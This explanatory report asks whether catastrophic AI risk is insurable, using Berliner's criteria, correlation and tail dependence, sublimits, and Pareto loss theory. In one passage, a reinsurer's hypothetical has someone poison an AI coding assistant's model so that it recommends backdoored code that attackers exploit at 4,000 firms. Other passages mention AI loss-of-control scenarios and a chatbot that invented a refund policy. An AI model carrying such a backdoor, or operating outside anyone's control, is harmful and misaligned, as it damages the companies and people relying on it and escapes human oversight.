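# Can catastrophic AI risk be insured? The classical insurability criteria applied

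## How insurers decide whether a risk can be insured

Under an insurance contract, a customer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a specified loss if it occurs. Insurers and economists judge new risks against a short list of conditions, the insurability criteria, which a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it on lasting terms. A recent candidate is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an artificial intelligence system causes or enables losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, in one event or a linked series of events, short of human extinction.

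The answer matters outside the insurance industry, because lenders often insist on cover before they will finance anything. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers wrote terrorism out of many policies. Borrowers could no longer meet the insurance terms of their bank loans, and as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recount, airlines grounded aircraft and large construction projects stopped until the US government stepped in. They fear a similar freeze if an AI disaster catches insurers unprepared. (Their lead author works for a company that offers AI insurance, so the report is partly a case for its own market.)

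### From claims to a premium

An insurer starts with the pure premium, which is the average claims cost it expects per policy. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, uses the example of fire cover for wooden houses in California. If 100,000 houses suffer a total of $20 million in fire damage in a year, the pure premium is $200 per house. The underwriter, who decides which risks to accept and at what price, then adjusts that figure for factors such as the value of the house and its distance from a hydrant.

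Customers pay more than the pure premium. The actuarial textbook *Premium Foundations* writes the full price as losses plus expenses plus underwriting profit. Expenses include selling the policy and handling claims. The underwriting profit must pay for capital, the money an insurer holds beyond its reserves for expected claims in case claims are far higher. Regulators typically set the minimum capital at what the insurer would need in a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years. Investors supply this capital and could earn a return elsewhere, so the premium includes a capital charge to compensate them for leaving it at risk. IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing* similarly treats the margin as a return on the equity behind the coverage limits plus an allowance for uncertainty. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability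 in Microinsurance Markets*, divide that allowance into one loading for ordinary fluctuations in claims and another for the possibility that the insurer has misestimated the average.

A hypothetical example shows how much the capital charge can matter. Suppose the house fires are unrelated, so that even a terrible year costs $30 million instead of the expected $20 million. The insurer then needs $10 million of capital. If investors want a 10 percent annual return, the charge is $1 million a year, or $10 a house on top of the $200 pure premium. Now suppose the insurer covers a single event with a 1 percent annual chance of costing $1 billion. The expected cost is $10 million a year, but the insurer needs nearly $1 billion of capital, which at 10 percent costs about $100 million a year. The capital charge is then about ten times the pure premium, compared with a twentieth for the houses. Insurers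 can reduce this charge by using the same capital to cover several catastrophes, but only if these are unrelated, like a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake, and so unlikely to strike in the same year.

Insurers also limit how much of a loss they have to pay. A deductible leaves the first part of the loss with the customer. With a 10 percent deductible on a $100,000 earthquake policy, the insurer owes nothing for the first $10,000 of damage. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, and there is often also a sublimit, which is a lower cap for a named kind of loss. The insurer can then buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In Kunreuther's example, the reinsurer pays the part of a disaster's cost between $50 million and $100 million, and the insurer pays the first $50 million and everything above $100 million.

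An insurer facing a large risk may decline it, reinsure it or charge extra for it, according to *Risk Loads for Insurers*. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* argues that losses big enough to threaten the reinsurers themselves have to go to broad securities markets or to government instead.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) set out nine criteria, in three groups, for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. Researchers have since applied these criteria, or very similar lists, to terrorism, climate and cyber risk.

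| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are independent of one another and predictable on average |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst single event does not threaten the insurer's solvency |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Losses come often enough to support an estimate |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Customers do not know or control too much that the insurer cannot see |
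| Market | Insurance premium | It covers the insurer's costs, including capital, and customers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | High enough to be worth buying, low enough for the insurer to bear |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law permits the cover |

Loss frequency is the contested criterion. Berliner wanted losses to be frequent. Biener and Eling replaced this with the size of the insured group, arguing that frequent losses are expensive to settle, which makes the premium larger than the benefit. A policy covering the developer of a very capable AI model does badly on both criteria, because the catastrophe would be rare and there are few such developers to insure.

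Shorter lists are common. Kunreuther requires only that the insurer can quantify the risk and set a premium for each class of customer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces Berliner's criteria to six. Most of the dispute over insuring AI catastrophes concerns five conditions: losses are largely independent, someone can estimate their probability, the maximum loss is bounded, moral hazard is manageable, and customers can afford the premium. The conditions on probability and maximum loss mostly cover average loss and loss frequency. The two societal criteria depend more on what legislators and courts decide than on evidence about AI.

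When losses are independent, an insurer can become safer by taking on more risk, because pooling many unrelated policies makes total claims more predictable relative to their size. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, used the term "the insurance company's paradox" for the need to build stability out of other people's uncertainties. The benefit of pooling shrinks or disappears under accumulation, where a single cause produces many claims on one insurer. House fires are normally a good example of independent losses, but in 1991 a single fire in Oakland destroyed 1,941 homes.

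Insurers need an estimate of a loss's probability to calculate the pure premium, which is the starting point for the price. For house fires, they can base the estimate on a long record of claims. Severe earthquakes are too rare for that, so insurers use models built by seismologists and engineers, and they sell cover based on these models even though the models can be badly wrong. Kunreuther notes that predicted damage from the Northridge earthquake in California was considerably lower than the actual losses. An article in the Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* calls it an oversimplification to demand a quantifiable probability, since a sufficiently accurate estimate is possible in most instances. How accurate the estimate must be depends on how much capital the insurer is putting at risk.

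Insurers need the possible loss to be bounded because a single event can put them out of business, as the New York fire of 1835 did to most of the city's fire insurers. A policy limit caps what the insurer owes on one contract, but not the number of contracts that one event can trigger. For earthquakes, insurers deal with this by adding up their exposure in a geographical zone and stopping at a set total, $250 million in one of Kunreuther's examples, but software has no obvious equivalent of an earthquake zone.

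Moral hazard is the tendency of an insured party to take less care, or more risk, because someone else will pay. Suppose a customer has a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, then grows careless after buying insurance, and the chance rises to 3 in 10. An insurer that charged $10 based on the old odds loses $20 on average. Adverse selection can also cause losses, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If careful and careless customers are offered the same price, the careless ones are more eager to buy, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart collects too little. Raising the premium can offset the losses from moral hazard, because customers know their own odds have worsened and will still pay, but under adverse selection it drives careful customers away.

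Problems with the other criteria can make insurance unaffordable. Insurers need more capital to cover correlated losses and add a loading when the probability is vague, so the premium may exceed what any customer would pay. Kunreuther distinguishes this from insurability itself, since an insurer may be able to quantify and price a risk but leave the market because there is too little demand at that price. A remedy for one problem may not solve another. For example, several insurers can share a loss that is too large for one of them, but sharing does not help when nobody can estimate the probability.

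### A matter of degree

None of the conditions has a fixed threshold. Trout and colleagues place insurability on a spectrum and say much depends on an insurer's appetite for risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) rated generative AI against all nine of Berliner's criteria in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives. They describe such ratings as inherently subjective.

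Insurers do cover some risks that meet these criteria poorly. People writing about AI most readily cite American nuclear power, which fits in some respects because it has few customers, little loss data and a frightening worst case. Trout and colleagues judge that insurers were nonetheless pricing the risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, divides coverage into three layers. Conventional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion above that, and the government backs the rest. Private insurers therefore cover only the first layer, with a known limit on their losses, rather than the full cost of a meltdown.

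The limits of insurability can also change. Berliner described how an insurer sets the highest probability of ruin it will accept, then brings its actual probability below that level by choosing, pricing and reinsuring its risks well. The difference gives it capacity to offer new kinds of cover, including cover for risks with no loss history. A risk that one company must refuse today may therefore be acceptable to a better-diversified company, or to the same company some years later.

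### How large a catastrophe

Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events than most writers on AI policy do. Trout and colleagues follow the insurers and set the threshold at hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. They judge that losses reaching the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding what they can pay. They call risks above about $50 billion societal-scale and consider them almost uninsurable in conventional private markets. They compare the middle of the range to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to a security program disabled computers around the world. By the estimates they cite, the outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Their examples for the top of the range are the attacks of September 2001, at roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at roughly $20 trillion.

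These bands are rules of thumb. The comparisons measure losses to the whole economy, while insurers pay only for what somebody has insured. Of the $150 billion attributed to the 2001 attacks, destroyed property accounts for about $42 billion and loss of life for about $14 billion. Most of the remainder was business lost because people were afraid. An event could be societal in scale and still cost insurers well under $50 billion.

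Three kinds of event cover the range of catastrophic AI risk. The smallest is probably a fault in a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many products and firms depend on. If an update made such a model unreliable, every company that used it for ordering, customer service or coding could lose money on the same day, as companies did in the CrowdStrike outage.

A large AI-enabled cyberattack is harder to classify. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with such a tool might cause a few hundred million dollars of damage, or might disable critical infrastructure and cause damage above the $50 billion threshold.

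The third kind is an AI-enabled attack or a loss of control that causes mass casualties. The attack might be bioterrorism carried out with an AI system's help. In a loss of control, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Either would very likely be societal in scale. This report excludes human extinction because no one would be left to pay a claim or be paid.

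### Whose loss the policy covers

Insurers assess the same event differently depending on who bought the policy. First-party cover pays for the customer's own losses, such as damaged property or interrupted business. Liability cover, also called third-party cover, pays what the customer owes to others it has harmed.

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, mainly needs liability cover, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on others. Its insurer pays only if the developer is legally responsible. According to Jia and colleagues, this typically requires that a third party suffered actual harm and that the provider caused it by breaching a duty or a contract. Many software providers also limit their liability in their terms of service. A huge loss could therefore produce only a modest claim. If the developer is liable, however, a single policy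 can be exposed to the whole catastrophe, up to its limit, and the insurer has only a handful of similar customers over whom to spread the cost. Moral hazard is also severe, because the developer decides how thoroughly to test the model and when to release it.

Deployers, the firms that use AI models in their work, are far more numerous, and so are the potential victims of an AI catastrophe, from hospitals to households. Their first-party insurers pay whether or not anyone was at fault. A hospital can keep a manual backup for its AI system, but it has little influence over the safety of the underlying model, so its own carelessness matters less. The greater concern is that losses may not be independent, since one faulty model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues think there are enough deployers for pooling to work, provided insurers control accumulation with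 exclusions and sublimits. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers, which would protect the insurers but leave deployers without cover for the first kind of catastrophe.

Deployers also need liability cover, because their customers may sue them. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. An insurer that covers both developers and deployers could have to pay several times for one faulty model: for the deployers' own losses, for their customers' claims against them, and for lawsuits against the developer.

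## Pooling theory: losses that strike many policyholders at once

There are enough deployers to form a pool, but a pool protects an insurer only if most of its members do not suffer losses at the same time. The principle behind pooling is the law of large numbers: over many independent trials, the share in which an event occurs settles close to its true probability. HMRC's *Economic basis of insurance*, part of the UK tax authority's guidance on insurers, illustrates this with car theft. Suppose thieves steal one car in ten each year. An insurer of ten cars expects one theft, but has about a one in four chance of two or more, which would at least double its claims. An insurer of 100,000 cars expects 10,000 thefts and will nearly always see between 9,800 and 10,200. (HMRC puts the chance of a number outside that range at about 1 percent. The exact figure is nearer 3.5 percent, which hardly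 affects the point.)

Pooling makes the average claim more predictable, but not smaller. *Pooling and Insurance*, a set of actuarial lecture notes, gives the example of 100 people who each have a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000. The expected loss is $100 per person whether or not they pool. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the average, drops from $995 for one person alone to about $100 for the average loss of the group. In general, if σ is the standard deviation of claims on one policy, the standard deviation of the average claim over n independent policies is σ/√n. The standard deviation matters because, as HMRC explains, an insurer's risk is the possibility that claims turn out worse than expected, not the sum of the risks it has taken over.

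### What a small correlation does

The σ/√n rule holds only for independent losses. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far two losses move together: it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall in step. For two policies, the lecture notes give the variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) as σ²(1 + ρ)/2. The same reasoning extends to n policies. The variance of total claims has n terms of σ², one for each policy, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average claim:

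σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change, so the standard deviation cannot fall below σ√ρ.

For example, suppose each policy has a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million claim. These are the results for total claims:

| Policies sold | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
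| 100 | $1 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $100 million | $10 billion |

If an insurer sells 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, total claims typically differ from their expected value by about a tenth. With a correlation of 0.01 between policies, they typically differ by about as much as the expected value, and selling a hundred times as many policies barely reduces this relative variation. Few people would notice a correlation this small, because it raises the chance that two given policyholders both claim in the same year only from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000.

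Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call such small positive links micro-correlations. The El Niño weather pattern, for instance, affects both fires in Australia and floods in California. Kousky and Cooke looked for micro-correlations in US flood insurance claims from 1980 to 2006, adjusting each county's claims for its residents' income. Between randomly chosen pairs of counties, the average correlation was 0.04, and 91 percent of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between the total claims of randomly chosen groups of 100 counties, the average correlation rose to 0.23, and with groups of 500 it reached 0.71.

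Correlated losses are a problem for reinsurers, which rely on combining the books of many insurers. If every pair of policies has correlation ρ, the losses on two separate books of N policies each have a correlation of Nρ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). For two books of 10,000 policies and a ρ of 0.01, that comes to 0.99. A reinsurer that took on both books would be almost no better diversified than if it held one.

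Kousky and Cooke also estimated how correlation between policies affects their price. They took an insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim, and required it to survive all but the worst year in 200. It had to charge 1.26 times the expected loss if the policies were independent, 1.85 times at a correlation of 0.001, and 3.58 times at 0.01. They compared these prices with what a risk-averse homeowner would pay. At 1.26 times the expected loss, insurance made sense for people whose home was between 37.5 and 98.8 percent of their wealth. Richer people did better to bear the risk themselves, and poorer people could not afford the premium. At 3.58 times, insurance was not worth buying at any level of wealth.

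Those multiples are probably too high for an insurer with investors, because they are calculated as if premiums alone had to cover the bad year. In the $100 million example above, the insurer would need about $258 million beyond expected claims to survive the worst year in 200. If investors supplied that money for a 10 percent annual return, customers would pay about $26 million a year for it, and the price would be about 1.26 times the pure premium instead of 3.58. Correlation of this size is expensive to insure but does not by itself make a risk uninsurable. But both calculations assume that total claims follow a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong when one cause produces many claims.

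### Losses that coincide only in extremes

A correlation measures how losses move together on average across good and bad years, but not how bad the worst year will be. Three hypothetical insurers each have the same 10,000 policies and $1 million claims as before. All three have expected claims of $100 million a year, a standard deviation of about $100 million and a correlation between policies of about 0.01.

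| How often a bad year comes | Claims in other years | Claims in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| One year in 2 | None | $200 million |
| One year in 100 | $90 million | $1.1 billion |
| One year in 10,000 | $99 million | $10 billion |

Suppose regulators require these insurers to hold enough capital for the worst year in 200. An insurer with a bad year every other year would need a little over $100 million beyond its premiums. An insurer with a bad year once in 100 years would need about $1 billion, and the cost of that capital would roughly double the premium. An insurer with a bad year once in 10,000 years could lose $10 billion but would need only about $25 million, because the rule doesn't count disasters that rare. Kousky and Cooke point out that a company managed to such a threshold has no reason to care how far a loss goes beyond it. Its customers don't press it to care either, because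 US states run guarantee funds that pay the claims of insolvent insurers, and the public ends up bearing the cost of the most extreme losses.

These cases differ in tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together. For two losses, it is measured by the probability that one is among its worst 1 percent of outcomes, given that the other is among its own worst 1 percent. The upper tail dependence is the value this probability approaches as the threshold shrinks to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. It is zero for independent losses, and also for losses with a joint normal distribution at any correlation below 1, even 0.9. An insurer that uses a normal model therefore assumes, perhaps without meaning to, that its most extreme losses will not coincide, even if the correlation it uses is accurate.

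Adding policies together can strengthen tail dependence, the tendency of losses to reach extremes together. Kousky and Cooke simulated variables with a correlation of about 0.02 and tail dependence too slight to see in a plot of any two of them. When they compared sums of 40 such variables, the sums had a correlation of 0.40 and their extremes clearly clustered. When they repeated the simulation with normal dependence, the sums had a correlation of 0.31, but their extremes did not cluster.

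Wind and flood damage in Florida are often independent, since a river can rise in calm weather and a windstorm can bring little rain, but a severe hurricane causes both. When Kousky and Cooke ranked monthly wind and flood claims by county for 2002 to 2006, the largest wind claims tended to coincide with the largest flood claims. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 also led to many claims on kinds of insurance that earlier catastrophes had not hit hard, including cargo, floating casino, car and life insurance.

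Insurers usually estimate correlations from past claims, which may not include the years that would reveal tail dependence. In the one-in-100 case above, ten years of claims would have about a 90 percent chance of including no bad year, and the policies would then look independent. British insurers had a similar problem after covering mortgage lenders against shortfalls on the sale of repossessed homes. According to HMRC, an economic downturn in 1990 put borrowers out of work and lowered house prices at the same time, and insurers that had spread their risk over many households suffered one large loss.

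A portfolio of AI policies could easily have the same pattern of quiet years followed by one in which a large share of customers claim. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 percent of the enterprise market for foundation models. Leung and colleagues think dependence on a few providers is harder to handle than hurricanes. A storm has an outside cause that everyone can observe, and its losses grow with measurable physical intensity. A faulty model update has no obvious equivalent of wind speed. How often AI failures strike many firms at once is an empirical question, but an insurer cannot answer it from a low correlation in its recent claims.

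### Bounding a loss without a probability

An insurer that cannot estimate how often many policyholders will suffer losses in the same year can still limit what such a year would cost it. In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re published a worked example in which a hypothetical insurer has 10,000 cyber policies for mid-sized companies, each with a limit of $2 million. Customers pay an average of $15,000 a year, or $150 million in total. In an ordinary year about 2 percent of them suffer a contained incident, such as ransomware on one network. The resulting 200 claims average $250,000 and total $50 million, an amount the insurer can predict from its own records.

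Suppose software developers at 4,000 of these customers use the same AI coding assistant. Someone poisons the assistant's underlying model so that it recommends code containing a hidden backdoor, and attackers then use the backdoor against all 4,000 companies at once. Gen Re argues that nobody can estimate the probability of this event, since no insurer has records of anything like it. But the insurer does know that its maximum loss is $8 billion (4,000 policies at $2 million each), which equals 53 years of premiums.

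Gen Re describes a sublimit as a remedy, which in this example would cap losses from a shared software source at $100,000 per policy. The same attack would then cost the insurer at most $400 million across the 4,000 affected policies, or 267 percent of annual premiums. If the insurer did not know which customers used the assistant, it could apply the sublimit to all 10,000 policies and get a maximum of $1 billion, or 667 percent of premiums. The insurer can calculate both maximums without estimating any probabilities.

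The sublimit greatly reduces the capital charge. After ordinary claims, and ignoring expenses, the insurer has $100 million of premium left. To be sure of surviving the attack at full limits, it would need another $7.9 billion of capital. At a 10 percent return, that would cost $790 million a year, more than five times its premium income. With the sublimit, it would need $300 million, at a cost of $30 million a year, or a fifth of its premiums.

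Gen Re chose the figures with reinsurance in mind. In much cyber reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the insurer's premiums and pays the same share of its claims, but only until claims reach a set multiple of premiums, generally around three. The insurer bears any claims above that. With the sublimit, losses from the attack plus ordinary losses total $450 million, exactly three times the premium.

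Leung and colleagues judge that dependence on a few foundation models fails the bounded-loss condition, because the number of customers who rely on them is large and growing. This fairly describes the whole market, but it need not apply to a single insurer, which can count its policies, write a sublimit into them and stop selling more. By Gen Re's arithmetic, an insurer can meet the condition even if it knows nothing about the probability of a loss.

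A $100,000 sublimit on each $2 million policy protects the insurer by leaving most of the loss with its customers. If the attack cost each of the 4,000 companies $2 million, the insurer would pay 5 percent of the total and the companies would bear the other $7.6 billion, or $1.9 million each. They would still have good cover for ordinary ransomware, but little for the catastrophe. By Berliner's criterion on cover limits, catastrophe cover that low may not be worth buying. With a frontier developer, the insurer's loss is simpler to cap, since a single liability policy has a single limit, but the uninsured loss could be far larger. The developer bears that loss first, and the people it has harmed bear whatever it cannot pay.

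### How the bound can fail

Gen Re notes that the $400 million figure is only as accurate as the insurer's map of which customers depend on which supplier. Such maps are hard to make. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, explains that an outside scan can establish that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but cannot easily determine what for. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date. CyberCube sells risk analytics to insurers, so the three know the data well but also have a product to sell. Trout and colleagues list the figures an insurer would want, such as the share of AI agents that rely on the same model providers, cloud companies or data sources, and say that nobody is systematically tracking them.

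In Gen Re's example, the map would also have to include companies that never used the coding assistant but bought software containing the backdoor from a firm that did. Each additional 1,000 customers would add $100 million to the maximum loss. Some common causes do not involve a supplier. Trout and colleagues point out that a single appeal court ruling could expand liability for AI developers or deployers across an insurer's whole portfolio, whichever models its customers used.

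Even with a complete map, the insurer must be able to show that a loss came from the shared source. Trout and colleagues warn that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell a foundation model's error from a customer's own configuration mistake. Suppose that 200 of the 4,000 companies, or 5 percent, successfully argue that their losses had some other cause and collect the full $2 million each. They would receive $400 million, and the remaining 3,800 would receive up to $380 million. The total could nearly double, to $780 million.

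Insurers and customers can also disagree about how many events have occurred. After the attacks of September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Courts have traditionally looked at whether losses were close together in time and place, but that test helps little with software. If attackers used the coding assistant's backdoor in two waves a month apart, and a court called them two events, the insurer could have to pay a per-event sublimit twice. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify when losses should be grouped together, for example by stating whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

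Gen Re's calculation covers one kind of policy, but an AI failure may trigger several. The insurer Chubb says a single AI incident can trigger multiple policies together, including cyber, crime, technology errors, media, general liability and directors' liability. Leung and colleagues give the example of attackers moving from one service to another through the access permissions that link them. An insurer could classify the incident as a cyberattack, as a failure of an AI agent, or as a general liability claim that the policy excludes. If an insurer has sold the same customer more than one of these policies, a sublimit in the cyber policy does not cap what the others pay. This is tail dependence across kinds of insurance, as in Hurricane Katrina, and the insurer can miss it if each department adds up only its own exposure.

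Older policies are a further difficulty because many neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them, so insurers may have to pay under the general terms. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Regulation Tomorrow's legal commentary *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), most policy wordings were not designed with AI liability in mind. It cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which thinks reliance on a few model providers makes correlated silent losses more likely. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks after the NotPetya malware of 2017, when losses fell under policies whose drafters had not considered them.

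Silent cover has no sublimit for AI losses, because an insurer would have to write one into the contract. Trout and colleagues add that managers cannot see where AI exposure is building up when it is spread across many kinds of policy. Suppose the insurer in Gen Re's example had also sold 2,000 of the affected companies older professional liability policies, with $1 million limits and no mention of AI. If each of those policies paid out its full limit, the insurer would lose another $2 billion, five times the maximum loss it had calculated for the attack.

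## Pooling theory: fat-tailed losses

Pooling can fail even when losses are independent, if a few of them are large enough to outweigh all the rest. Car theft is not like this, because no thief steals a car worth a thousand times the average. Earthquake, fire and cyber losses can be. The usual model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds an amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

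Here m is the smallest loss, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If m is $1 million and α is 2, one loss in 100 exceeds $10 million and one in a million exceeds $1 billion. If α is 0.8, about one in six exceeds $10 million and one in 250 exceeds $1 billion. In practice the formula often fits only the larger losses in a record, and m is then the smallest loss it fits.

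### Averages that do not settle

The variance of a Pareto loss is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, as Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. If the smallest possible loss, m, is $1 million, losses can be sorted into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. Each higher band contains fewer but larger losses. When α is 1, these two effects cancel, and every band adds about $2.3 million to the mean. There is no last band, so the mean is infinite. When α is 0.8, each band adds 1.58 times as much as the one below, so the mean is again infinite. When α is 1.2, each band adds 0.63 times as much as the one below, and the mean is αm/(α − 1), or $6 million.

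With an infinite mean, the law of large numbers fails, and the average of past claims grows without limit as claims accumulate. For an m of $1 million and an α of 0.8, the average would typically be around $15 million after 100 losses, $60 million after 10,000 and $200 million after a million. It drifts down for long periods, then jumps when a record loss arrives. However many losses accumulate in this example, their total is on average only about five times the largest one. An insurer that based its premiums on past claims would usually charge too little, and its accounts would not show this until the next jump.

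When α is between 1 and 2, the average settles, but slowly. To halve its typical error, an insurer needs four times as many claims if the variance is finite, but 64 times as many if α is 1.2.

The mean loss can also be infinite because an insurer cannot tell which customers tend to have large losses. *Heavy-Tailed Loss Frequencies from Mixtures of Negative Binomial and Poisson Counts* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each customer's losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If the reciprocal of the average loss is also exponentially distributed across customers, the insurer faces a Pareto-type tail with an exponent of 1. If instead the average loss is exponentially distributed, as in *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (Powers and Xu, 2025), the overall mean is finite. Martin Weitzman's dismal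 theorem also depends on uncertainty about a distribution's parameters.

### Sharing losses with an infinite mean

Suppose two insurers each have $10 million of capital, and each faces one independent Pareto loss with an m of $1 million and an α of 1. Alone, each has a 10 percent chance of a loss greater than its capital. If they split both losses equally, each fails when the average of the two exceeds $10 million. The chance that the average exceeds x is

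m/x + (m²/2x²) ln(2x/m − 1)

which comes to 11.5 percent. The term m/x is the chance of failure alone, and the rest is positive for any x above m, so sharing makes failure more likely whatever their capital. If α were 3, sharing would instead cut the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

When n insurers split their losses equally, each pays 1/n of every insurer's loss. A single loss must then be n times larger to ruin an insurer. With a Pareto tail, a loss that large is n^α times less likely, but any of n losses could now cause ruin. If capital is very large compared with m, each insurer's chance of ruin is therefore about n^(1 − α) times what it would be without pooling. With 100 insurers, this factor is 0.0001 when α is 3, about 0.4 when α is 1.2, and about 2.5 when α is 0.8.

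Eugene Fama published an early result of this kind in 1965, according to *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026). The later theorems are stronger. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that splitting losses raises the chance of exceeding every level of capital above the minimum loss, not only very high ones. The proof assumes that all the losses have the same infinite-mean distribution, which can be any Pareto distribution with an α of 1 or less, or one of several related distributions. The losses must also be independent, or negatively related in the sense that a small loss for one insurer makes small losses for the others less likely. A version of the result covers catastrophes that happen only occasionally, whether one event triggers all the losses or each has its own cause.

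The theorem cannot hold for losses with a finite mean. Sharing does not change the mean, so a shared loss cannot be more likely than an unshared one to exceed every amount. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions, including one to Pareto losses that are not identically distributed. According to *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024), the result holds whatever the insurer's attitude to risk, but it reverses when the Pareto quantities are gains, so an investor in research projects with infinite-mean profits should spread the money as widely as possible.

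*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) questions the interpretation that diversification is harmful. People normally think of risk as deviation from the mean. When the mean is infinite, a larger deviation from it means a smaller loss, so deviation is desirable in these theorems. This is a fair point about the word "risk", but an insurer with fixed capital is still more likely to run out of money if it shares losses.

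Trading the losses does not solve the problem either. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, studied a market in which insurers can trade parts of one another's losses. As Chen and Wang summarize the result, insurers may swap whole losses at equilibrium, but none ends up holding more than one. Both sides may still benefit if outside investors with a greater tolerance for risk take over losses, but the benefit comes from moving a loss to someone better able to bear it rather than from spreading it.

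### The nondiversification trap

All of this assumes that an insurer pays its losses in full, however large. But insurers have limited liability, so shareholders owe nothing more once the company's capital is gone. This caps each loss for shareholders, so the mean is finite, and diversification becomes worthwhile again if it is wide enough.

Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden showed in 2009 that insurers may never share risks widely enough to benefit from diversification, which they called a nondiversification trap. They assumed that losses are independent and heavy-tailed, and that insurers have limited liability and can each take on only a few risks, so they need reinsurance to spread them further. Under these conditions the value of diversification can be U-shaped, meaning that sharing risks with a few others makes an insurer worse off, while sharing with many makes it better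 off.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each insurer has $100 million of capital and covers one independent risk, with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion loss. This is not a Pareto distribution, but the loss is far larger than one insurer's capital, which is enough to produce the U shape. Ignoring premiums, these are the results of sharing losses equally:

| Insurers in the pool | Each insurer's share of one loss | Annual chance that an insurer fails | Amount claimants receive after one loss |
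|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 1% | $100 million |
| 5 | $200 million | 4.9% | $500 million |
| 11 | $91 million | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| 25 | $40 million | 0.2% | $1 billion |

In a pool of five, any one of the five catastrophes bankrupts all five insurers. Claimants recover more than they would from a lone insurer, because five companies' capital is available to pay them, but the shareholders do worse. Limited liability makes staying alone attractive, because a lone insurer leaves $900 million of its loss to the claimants.

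Insurers do better by sharing risk only when at least 11 take part. If each expects the others to stay out, none has a reason to join, even though the industry has enough capital for a pool that would make all of them safer. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden concluded that insurers may then decline to offer catastrophe cover, and that a central agency could help coordinate them.

Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Will Catastrophic Cyber-Risk Aggregation Thrive in the IoT Age?*, applied this reasoning to cyber insurance. They modelled reinsurance as a two-stage game and found more than one equilibrium. In the bad one, insurers offer neither reinsurance nor ordinary cyber cover, even when losses are independent and the insurers have enough spare capacity between them. They recommend government intervention. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that cyber losses are extremely heavy-tailed.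 They acknowledge that some empirical studies found thinner tails, but consider the data too poor to settle the question.

A mutual insurer owned by frontier developers could fall into the same trap, since it would have few members and each could cause a loss larger than the whole fund. The American nuclear industry's shared layer of cover avoids the coordination problem because the law requires reactor operators to contribute.

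### The expected cost under a limit

Even if a risk has an infinite mean loss, the average payment under a policy with a limit is finite, and most commercial policies have limits. An infinite mean therefore doesn't prove that no insurer can set a premium. Milliman's *Making the uninsurable insurable* argues that such a risk "truly is uninsurable", because even a company with infinite capital would lose money on average. This is correct for a policy without a limit.

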